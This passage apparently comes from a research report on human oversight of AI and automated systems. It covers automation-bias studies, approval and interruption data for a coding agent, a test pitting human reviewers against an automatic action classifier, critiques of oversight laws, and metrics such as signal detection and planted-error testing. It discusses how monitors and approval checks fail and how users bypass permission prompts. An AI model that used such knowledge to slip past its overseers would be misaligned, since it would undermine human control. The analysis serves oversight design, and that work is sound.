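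People also find it hard to monitor automated systems. Citing laboratory research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. When a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking it may be able to judge whether a result looks acceptable, but can't check each step in real time.

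Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Blade inspectors could also get too little practice. Those who once read whole scans know what sound material looks like, but new recruits who see only marked regions may never learn it. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983, when most of the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators whose successors would not have their skills.

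Her paper argues from other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Later experiments have mostly tested the simpler question of whether people notice an error when they still have the skill to see it.

### Whether overseers notice errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. For each image, the radiologists chose a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. They also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

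| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a report by RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. They did better than the less experienced readers, but still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

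A smaller experiment found a stronger benefit from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With only 30 readings in each group, the exact numbers are uncertain. But if experience protects people from a machine's mistakes, Bainbridge's worry about how the next generation will get that experience becomes more serious.

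Both studies of radiologists concern advice that people see and wrongly accept. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, distinguishes this from an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. The blade inspectors face mainly errors of omission, and experience doesn't help them find problems in regions that nobody opens.

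People can also pass on a machine's errors without trusting it much. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

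About a third of the professionals made their choices without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants who received advice which model they were using, and warned those using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

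The professionals followed both models about equally. Those without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model. The generic model led to discrimination against women and against Italians. But even when one applicant's grade was two points better, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow a machine algorithm aversion, and say they did not find automation bias.

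This result is evidence against relying on overseers' scepticism alone. A weak influence on each choice can still change who gets the jobs overall, even if no single choice looks wrong. The warning did not prevent this influence either, which is a reason to doubt that the awareness required by Article 14 will have much effect on its own. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first when these conflicted with fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

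People who review language-model output have a different task, because a fluent text may contain a single false sentence. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, such as a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it properly.

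Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. Since about two-thirds or more of the physicians failed to fix each error, some must have edited a draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would therefore overestimate how well that review protects patients. Three-quarters of the physicians said they found the drafts safe. The experiment doesn't show that patients would be better off without drafts, because busy physicians also make mistakes in replies they write themselves.

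### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

Software agents produce far more data on oversight than hospitals do, because every request for approval leaves a record. The main public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

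The 97% alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests may be harmless. The difference between plans and single requests is more informative. A plan gives the user something to disagree with, such as an approach they dislike, while a single command mid-job is often routine and hard to judge. But users may reject plans because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous mistakes.

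Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point avoided permission requests by switching off the checks or choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Earlier figures from the company, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, suggest that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users do so more often.

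Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text. With experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. This could be an improvement, since a person who interrupts has presumably noticed something, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions went ahead without an interruption.

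Anthropic also tested attention more directly, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. An outside vendor recruited them for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run, replaced one permission request on screen. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A second AI system that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

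The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. They refused six commands that it allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. They also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who approve requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

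These figures come from a company explaining why it has made the automatic check the default for most customers. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. The 89% is also hard to judge because a check that blocked every command would catch 100%, and the announcement does not include the number of harmless commands this check blocks.

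Even allowing for all this, asking a person to approve a long series of small actions looks like a poor safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is a sensible use of human attention but, as Bainbridge would point out, it leaves people with the hardest decisions and less routine work to learn from.

### What short sessions leave out

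Most experimenters plant errors far more often than a good system would make them. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the second set were wrong, and in the patient-message study, 22% of the drafts contained errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The high error rate could bias results in either direction. People who see several errors in an hour may become wary and catch more than they would at work. But *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the concern that radiologists may also change what they count as suspicious when a set contains more cancers than usual.

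Participants in experiments also have to respond to the AI output they are given, whereas people at work can ignore it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports from audit logs that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so the low figure is not evidence that staff checked the drafts carefully. But because most drafts went unused, researchers can't estimate harm to patients by multiplying a laboratory error rate by the number of drafts.

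Average accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure. Each experiment counts every error in its task equally, and a review that combines experiments then puts a misnamed bird and a missed tumour on the same scale. Human oversight may be worthwhile even if it slightly lowers average accuracy, provided it prevents a few disasters. Testing this would require either a huge number of ordinary cases or a specially selected set of dangerous ones, which would again make the error rates artificial.

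A single session also can't test Bainbridge's main claim, because skills take months or years to fade. A proper test would follow two similar groups of inspectors for a year or more. One group would read only marked regions, and the other would regularly read whole scans. Researchers would then ask both groups to read new scans without AI. If the first group had become worse, the factory would know how much skill its inspectors had lost by reading only marked regions to save time.

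Short experiments can also underestimate how well people would work with AI after practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed data on human–AI combinations and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Most experiments give people little chance to learn when the AI tends to fail. A radiologist who works with the same system for a year might learn its weaknesses if someone reports back on how the cases turned out.

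### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Lawmakers have often required human oversight without waiting for evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Many make oversight a condition of using an algorithm. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review".

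Green argues that such rules can do harm. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the rules require. The rules therefore permit faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and give the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. Elish described a similar transfer of blame after accidents, but Green also argues that the overseer's presence helps the system get approved.

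The experiments give considerable support to Green's claim about human performance. But Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. Sterz and colleagues also count later corrections as oversight, and these don't depend on catching each error as it happens.

Green's claim about legitimacy depends on what governments would do without the rule. Adding an ineffective overseer makes things worse if the agency would otherwise have rejected a doubtful algorithm. But if the agency would have run the algorithm with no overseer, an overseer who catches only a seventh of the dangerous errors is an improvement, as long as nobody removes other safeguards because the overseer is there. None of the experiments tests how agencies make this choice, so his claim is plausible but not established.

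Defenders of oversight can also reply, with some evidence, that its failure in one design doesn't mean it will fail in all of them. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on bad advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. It also found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the re-analysis on human learning, explanations were associated with better team results when participants also received feedback on outcomes, and with worse results when they did not.

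This evidence is encouraging, but much of it comes from comparing different studies, so something other than the feedback may explain the results. Relying less on AI also isn't always an improvement. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals ignored advice that would have earned them more. And feedback is often missing where oversight matters most. For example, a bank learns whether its borrowers repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

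Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Well-designed oversight could pass this test, so the reply to Green partly supports adopting his proposal.

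They still disagree about what to do without good evidence. Green would keep the algorithm out of use. This protects people from bad algorithms but also delays good ones that might have replaced biased or inconsistent officials. The delay seems easier to justify for decisions such as whether to jail someone before trial or investigate a family than for sorting an agency's post. An agency could shorten the delay by running a trial with planted errors and counting how many its staff catch. It should do this before the system goes live, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

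## How role clarity, shared responsibility and oversight can be measured

Counting the planted errors that staff catch is not enough to measure oversight, because someone who rejected every output would catch them all. Role clarity and shared responsibility are also easy to mismeasure. A worker can feel certain about a role that a colleague understands differently, and a person can change many of a machine's decisions without improving any. Researchers have measures that avoid some of these problems, but they developed several of those measures long before anyone supervised an AI agent.

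### Role clarity

*Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations*, by Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970), introduced the best-known questionnaire on the subject. It has 14 statements, according to *Role Stress*, a review by QIC-WD, a US centre that studies child welfare staff. Six statements, including "I know what my responsibilities are", concern role ambiguity, which means not knowing what one is supposed to do. The other eight concern role conflict, which means facing incompatible demands.

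People rate each statement from 1 to 7. McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a shorter version for students, reverses the scores for statements such as "I know exactly what is expected of me", so a higher score means more ambiguity. Rizzo and colleagues tested the questionnaire on managers and found that scores tended to correlate in the expected directions with job satisfaction, anxiety and the wish to leave.

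An average can hide the most important answer. Suppose a blade inspector fully agrees with five of the six statements on ambiguity and fully disagrees with the last. After reversal, the scores are five 1s and one 7, so the average is 2, close to perfect clarity, even if the inspector's one doubt is about who may stop a shipment. The statements are also general, so an employer would have to add its own about the AI system, such as "I know when I may override it".

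People may also claim more clarity than they have. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* repeated the test with 540 people in five samples and found that the wish to make a good impression affected answers on ambiguity but not on conflict. An overseer may be especially reluctant to admit to an employer that their role is unclear. Wright State University's *Role Stressor Scales* offer a newer six-item measure meant to fix problems in earlier ones. Three of its items are reverse-scored, so someone who ticks 7 throughout gets a middle score of 4. This exposes careless answers, but not an employee who reads each item and chooses the most flattering answer.

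Even honest answers measure only how clear a role feels. If two inspectors each believe that the other reads the unmarked regions, both can score perfectly even though nobody reads them. A simple check is to ask everyone separately who does each task, then compare the names. The table shows invented answers from four people connected with the blade system. The last column gives the share of the six possible pairs of people who named the same party.

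| Task | Inspector | Supervisor | Quality manager | Fujitsu engineer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a marked region | Inspector | Inspector | Inspector | Inspector | 100% |
| Clear an unmarked region | Nobody | Network | Inspector | Quality manager | 0% |
| Report a missed defect to Fujitsu | Supervisor | Supervisor | Quality manager | Quality manager | 33% |
| Decide when to retrain the network | Engineer | Engineer | Quality manager | Engineer | 50% |

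Average agreement is 46%, but the individual rows are more useful. Everyone agrees about the task the inspector does all day, but they disagree about what happens when the network is wrong, which is when people most need to know their roles. Two people picking at random from four names would agree 25% of the time, so 33% agreement is hardly better than guessing.

Even if all four agree, the arrangement may still be a bad one. They could all answer "nobody" for the unmarked regions, or name an inspector who cannot open them. The employer should therefore compare the answers with the written division of tasks and with records of who did the work. It should also ask separately who performs a task and who has to answer for it, because "the network" can be a correct answer only to the first question.

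When roles change during the work, people need to know who has each task at that moment. A researcher could pause a simulated flight at random, ask the pilot which tasks the assistant is handling, and compare the answer with the log. A pilot who is right 19 times out of 20 usually knows who is doing what, but the one mistake could leave nobody handling the radio. A questionnaire about feelings makes no sense for the assistant, so engineers can instead compare its permissions with its written role. This check would reveal, for example, that an agent meant only to read files also has permission to delete them, which a staff survey would not find.

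### Shared responsibility

Measuring shared responsibility requires first choosing one sense of "responsibility". *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018; journal version 2020) measures causal responsibility, the person's contribution to what the person and machine do together. It does not measure blame, accountability or liability.

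The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. For an outcome Z with several possible values, each with probability p, the entropy is:

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

Douer and Meyer define the person's share as the uncertainty left in the outcome once the machine's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

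Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine's part) / H(Z)

The machine's part covers everything it measured, concluded and selected. For a simple alarm, that is just whether it sounded. The person's share is 0 if knowing the machine's part lets an observer predict the outcome perfectly, and 1 if knowing it doesn't help at all.

Suppose an alarm sounds in half of all cases, and a person decides each time whether to stop a production line. The person follows the alarm 90% of the time, stopping the line when it sounds and letting it run when it doesn't, and does the opposite in the other 10%. The line then stops in half of all cases, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Someone who knows whether the alarm sounded is still unsure whether the person followed it:

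−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The person's share is therefore about 0.47. The same calculation gives these results for other people:

| How often the person follows the alarm | Person's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 0% (always does the opposite) | 0 |

The share measures how unpredictable the person's decisions are to an observer who knows only the alarm, so it differs from the percentage of decisions that the person changes. Changing one in ten gives a share of nearly a half, because the observer can't tell which ones the person will change. The odd-looking result in the last row follows from the definition, because someone who always does the opposite of the alarm is as predictable from it as someone who always obeys it.

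The formula does not account for whether a decision was right, so random overrides score as high as well-judged ones. Suppose the alarm is right 90% of the time, with its errors split evenly between false alarms and missed faults. One person overrides it exactly when it is wrong, and another overrides it at random 10% of the time. Both have a share of 0.47, although the first is always right and the second is right in 82% of cases, which is worse than the alarm alone.

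A low share of responsibility isn't necessarily a fault. Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an ideal operator of an autonomous weapon, who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of it. The machine classifies each object as a target or not, and the operator decides whether to attack. The operator's share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. A law that required a share of at least 50% would force such an operator to override correct classifications.

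The operator's ideal share of responsibility rises when the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how serious each kind of error is. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the machine is three times as good as the operator. The operator's share is under 10% when the operator and designers weigh errors alike. It rises to between 40% and 50% when the operator requires more than ten times as much evidence before attacking as the machine does, or less than a tenth as much. An operator who cares more than the designers about sparing civilians has a good reason to overrule an accurate machine.

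Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the shares of responsibility calculated for ideal users with those of real users. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from systems of different quality. The calculated shares correlated strongly with participants' actual shares and with their own ratings of their contribution, except among participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on the system too little, so they took a larger share than an ideal user would have. A manager who saw only the larger share might have mistaken this under-reliance for useful involvement.

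An average share can also hide a task that nobody does. Suppose the blade network marks 20 of every 100 regions, the inspector confirms defects in two of those, and the other 80 pass automatically. Since 2% of all regions fail, the entropy of the final verdict is 0.141 bits. Once the network's marks are known, only the marked regions are uncertain. Of these, 10% fail, so the remaining entropy is 0.2 × 0.469, or 0.094 bits. The inspector's share is therefore about 0.66, even though the inspector has no influence on four-fifths of the blade. A company should calculate the share separately for each kind of machine output. Unmarked regions always pass, so their outcome has no uncertainty to divide and the inspector contributes nothing there.

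The model describes averages over many cases, so it can't divide responsibility for a particular accident. Douer and Meyer discuss an alternative by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which scores each party 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed for that party's action to decide the outcome. Suppose a payment needs two approvals from a panel of three, and all three approve a fraudulent one. No single refusal would have stopped it, but if one member had refused, either of the others could have stopped it by refusing too. N is therefore 1, and each approver scores 1/2. If only two had approved, either could have stopped the payment by refusing, so each would score 1.

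These scores don't have to add up to 1, which suits teams. Suppose the network missed a defect and a manager had told inspectors to skip unmarked regions. If correcting either one would have caught the defect, both score 1. Douer and Meyer object that the method works only for a known set of actions and ignores probability, which makes it a poor guide for designers. That is less of a problem for an investigator, who usually knows what people did. But no formula can settle whether an inspector would have noticed the defect, so the investigator still has to find that out.

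### Oversight as signal detection

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overturning a correct one. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong.

The theory uses two numbers to describe an overseer: sensitivity and the criterion, or threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains sensitivity as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them. An overseer with a high threshold needs a lot of evidence before rejecting anything.

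Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each check every output. Reviewer A catches 30 of the wrong outputs but overturns 95 of the 950 correct ones. Reviewer B catches 15 wrong outputs and overturns 19 correct ones.

To calculate sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", a statistician converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, called a z-score, and subtracts:

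d′ = z(share of wrong outputs caught) − z(share of correct outputs overturned)

Reviewer A catches 60% of the wrong outputs, which has a z-score of 0.25, and overturns 10% of the correct ones, which has a z-score of −1.28. The difference between the z-scores is 1.53. For reviewer B, the rates are 30% and 2%, the z-scores are −0.52 and −2.05, and the difference is again 1.53. Each reviewer's threshold, c, is the average of their two z-scores with the sign reversed.

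| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Correct outputs overturned, of 950 | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 | – |
| Threshold (c) | 0.51 | 1.29 | – |
| Errors left if every catch is corrected | 115 | 54 | 50 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but A rejects outputs more readily. As a result, A looks twice as good as B when measured by catch rate, but half as good when measured by the errors left after review. On the second measure, both look worse than having no reviewer.

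The choice between them depends on how much loss each kind of error causes. The next table assigns one unit of loss to each wrongly overturned output and excludes reviewers' wages.

| Cost of a missed error | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 54 | 50 | No review |
| 3 | 155 | 124 | 150 | Reviewer B |
| 10 | 295 | 369 | 500 | Reviewer A |

B is the best choice when a missed error is between about 1.3 and 5.1 times as harmful as a wrongly overturned output. Above that range, A is better. An online shop checking product descriptions might need neither, and a hospital checking doses might want someone even stricter than A.

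The same theory gives the best threshold for a given reviewer. When 5% of outputs are wrong, and missing a wrong output is as serious as overturning a correct one, a reviewer should overturn an output only if what they see is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. If missing a wrong output is ten times as serious, the figure falls to 1.9. By this formula, A's threshold is best when missing a wrong output is about 8.6 times as serious as overturning a correct one, and B's is best when it is about 2.6 times as serious. Reviewers have to guess how serious each error is if their employer never tells them.

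Separating the two numbers also shows what a change in working practice has achieved. A manager who tells B to be stricter may make B as strict as A, which would double B's catch rate without improving B's sensitivity. Training or a better display could raise sensitivity, which would reduce one kind of error without adding to the other. *Beyond Accuracy* proposes a similar distinction for language models that review other systems' work. It argues that showing these models a more detailed record of how the work was done shifts their threshold towards rejection, so they reject more correct work.

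Low sensitivity can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether overseers get the relevant cues in time and whether they notice them. Confusing screens, too little time, poor training or tiredness can keep people from noticing. If a recruiter misses a bad rejection because the software never displays the second page of the CV, training the recruiter to pay closer attention won't help.

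The denominator must also include every wrong output, even those that never reached a person. Suppose the blade network marks 95% of defects and inspectors recognise 95% of the defects in marked regions. The team then catches 95% of 95%, or about 90% of all defects. A test that showed inspectors only marked regions would give a figure of 95%, because it would leave out the defects the network failed to mark, which are about half of those the team misses.

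The model's usual formula assumes that correct and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and the match between A and B depends on this assumption. The formula also gives no finite value for someone who never overturns a correct output, which can easily happen in a short test.

### Why rare errors require planted test cases

Reviewers A and B faced one error in every 20 outputs, but a good system might make one in every 1,000. Someone who reads 200 outputs a day would then meet a real error about once a week, or roughly 50 times in a working year. If the reviewer catches 30 of them, the employer has a record of the 30 catches but not of the 20 misses, unless someone later complains. A reviewer who caught every error would leave the same record if the system made only 30 errors.

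An employer can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting errors, because it then knows how many there are. Estimating the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes around 100 errors. If real errors occur about once a week, collecting that many would take two years, and someone would have to find them all without relying on the reviewer. Planting four errors in each day's work produces 100 in five weeks. The rate at which the reviewer wrongly overturns correct outputs is easier to measure, because nearly all ordinary outputs are correct and a second person can check the ones the reviewer rejected.

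But four planted errors a day would make errors about 21 times as common as usual, which could make reviewers more wary and inflate the catch rate. Planting one every other day would disturb the work less but take 200 working days to plant 100 errors. A sensible compromise is to run a short, intensive test for serious weaknesses before a system goes live, then plant errors at a low rate for as long as it is in use.

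A planted error must not cause harm if the reviewer lets it through. Software can intercept a false payment before any money moves, but a false alarm on a real factory line might stop production. The planted cases also have to resemble the mistakes that matter. A doctor who catches obvious spelling errors in a patient's letter might still overlook a missing drug warning. The blade manufacturer could run old scans with known defects through the whole system. If the network failed to mark one, the inspector would never see it, and the test would correctly record a miss by the team.

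*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding the system not hurt their careers, for instance through an hourly output target. An employer testing overseers can't reuse the training cases, because people may remember them. A test with unlimited time won't predict what overseers do on a normal day, when a manager is counting completed files.

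### Checklists and empirical tests

Testing oversight with planted errors takes time and money, so companies will be tempted to prove compliance by filling in a form instead. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a position paper that reports no experiment, compares the two approaches and describes the practical difficulties of each.

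A checklist turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into statements that an auditor can tick. For example, the auditor might confirm that overseers have been adequately trained to understand the system's capacities and limitations, that a stop button exists, and that someone has told overseers about their tendency to trust AI too much. In an empirical test, evaluators would instead watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions.

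The lone reviewer of ten AI agents, who has two hours of approvals to read every hour, could pass all three items on the checklist with a working button, a training certificate and a leaflet on automation bias. This is the main weakness of checklists, which Langer and colleagues say risk assuming compliance without ensuring that oversight works. An empirical test at the normal workload would probably show within a day that the reviewer can't keep up.

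Empirical tests require people who know how to design and interpret studies, and a small company may have none. Results from one workplace may not apply in another, since someone who monitors driverless cars needs to stay alert for hours while someone who reviews credit decisions may need ethical training. Langer and colleagues also note that it's unclear how often to repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

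A lack of ground truth is harder to fix with money. To count the errors that reviewers catch, testers must know which outputs are wrong. They can easily identify a wrong drug dose, but not an unfair ranking of job applicants, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. A recruiter who overturns a ranking could make it fairer under one definition and less fair under another. Testers can still plant cases that nearly everyone would call unfair, such as two applications that are identical except for the names but get very different scores. But a recruiter who catches these may do no better than chance on subtler cases.

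Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. It may be better to choose between them by the type of question. A checklist suits anything an auditor can establish by inspection, such as whether the stop button works and who has the authority to press it. An empirical test suits questions about performance, such as whether overseers recognise errors, because even a clear checklist result provides no evidence about that. The European draft standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which may reflect a similar view.

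Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, companies can claim after the fact that almost any arrangement was the best possible. One remedy is to require companies to state before a test which errors they will plant, how many their overseers must catch and what they will do if the overseers miss too many. Companies can still choose an easy test, but a regulator could then see how easy it was.

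### Quality models and readiness levels

International standards already name some of the qualities that an oversight test should examine. ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), defines two:

- User controllability is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in an AI system's functioning in time.
- Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard.

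The standard places controllability under usability and intervenability under security. Controllability lets a user redirect an assistant that talks too much, for example, while intervenability lets a worker stop a robot arm before it hits a colleague. To intervene, the worker must be able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. ISO/IEC considers intervenability more fundamental than operability, the degree to which a system has features that let people operate and control it.

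Both definitions use the word "degree" but give no unit. One possible unit is the proportion of attempted interventions that reach a safe state in time. If testers try to stop a robot 200 times and succeed 196 times before it would cause harm, the result is 98%. For a software agent, they could count the actions it takes after someone presses stop. An agent that takes one action per second and needs three seconds to halt will take about three more actions, any of which could be a deletion.

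A test of a machine's stop button should include the operator who would have to press it. If harm is five seconds away and the machine takes one second to stop, the operator has four seconds to notice, understand and act. Testing with a technician whose finger is already on the button shows how quickly the machine stops, but not whether an operator who is reading another screen would press it in time.

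ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) gives guidance on evaluating these qualities but "does not state exact measurements and thresholds", because they vary with the system. This is reasonable for a document that covers systems as different as chatbots and factory robots, but it leaves buyers with little to put in a contract. According to ISO/IEC, the planned second edition will contain a set of quality measures. A working group has prepared a draft.

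SC 42 is also revising the quality model. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* reproduces the draft, which keeps both definitions but adds the vocabulary of controllers and control points from ISO/IEC TS 8200. A controller may be a machine, so a system that only another program can stop might now count as having "user controllability". A buyer who wants a person to be able to stop the system should specify that. The draft still needs editing, since the note under its definition of "control" is about social sustainability. Voting closed on 12 March 2026, and ISO/IEC still lists the draft at that stage. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date.

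The Human Readiness Level scale is a broader measure of whether a system is ready for the people who will use it. The American National Standards Institute approved the nine-level scale in September 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Technical Standards* page. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* explains that the levels match those of the older Technology Readiness Level scale, which runs from a basic idea to a system ready for use. At level 4, for example, engineers test components in a laboratory while human-factors specialists use models and trials of parts of the task to compare designs.

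The upper levels require evidence from real use. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, a system at level 9 has operated successfully across its full range of conditions, with systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together. At level 8, developers test the finished hardware and software with representative users.

The scale's main advantage is that it gives people a single number to compare with technical readiness. If a drone is at technology level 8 and human level 4, a manager can see that its designers have neglected the operators. The US Department of Defense has adopted the scale and says it previously had no way to quantify this kind of maturity for its purchases. DSIAC's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) dates the announcement to 1 August 2025.

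However, Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard defines the levels but not a process for producing the data behind a rating, and relies on the organisation's existing policies. Two companies could therefore give the same level to systems they tested very differently. The blade system might do well in a trial with real inspectors and finished software if nobody looked for defects in unmarked regions. A readiness level can help decide when to test with people, but it can't replace a catch rate or a check on who has which task.

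### Pass marks, transfer and change over time

There is no metric yet for deciding how good a team has to be. Under a minimum sensitivity, reviewers A and B would pass or fail together, even in a hospital where B's threshold would let too many errors through. A minimum catch rate would favour A, even in a shop where A does more harm than good. Regulators could instead limit the expected harm, but they would first have to decide how many wrongly refused loans are as bad as one wrongly granted. That is a political choice, and engineers make it whenever they pick a threshold, even if they don't discuss it.

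Any pass mark must also allow for chance. An overseer who catches all of 20 planted errors may still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1%, an overseer would have to catch around 300 planted errors without missing any. Few employers will run such a long test for each member of staff. They could combine results from people who do the same job, which would measure the group's performance but might hide one person who misses a lot.

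Test results may also transfer poorly to the workplace, because people in a test usually know they are being watched and may have more time and fewer interruptions. An employer can check this by having a second person review a random sample of ordinary work and comparing the findings with the test results. With one error in 1,000 outputs, however, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about five errors, so the comparison could reveal a very large difference but not a moderate one.

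Teams also change after the test. Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the person and the machine behave in a stable way, so its results can be badly misleading when they don't. Suppose someone follows the 50/50 alarm 80% of the time for six months and then every time for the next six. Over the whole year, they followed it 90% of the time, which gives a share of 0.47, but their share was 0.72 in the first half and zero in the second. Douer and Meyer recommend repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles.

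A fixed yearly test could miss such a change for months, so it makes more sense to repeat tests after events likely to change the team's performance, such as a new model version, a new type of case or a change in workload. Continuous planting could detect slower changes. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, the employer still has to find out why. The reviewers may have become careless, or the new model may make errors that are harder to see.
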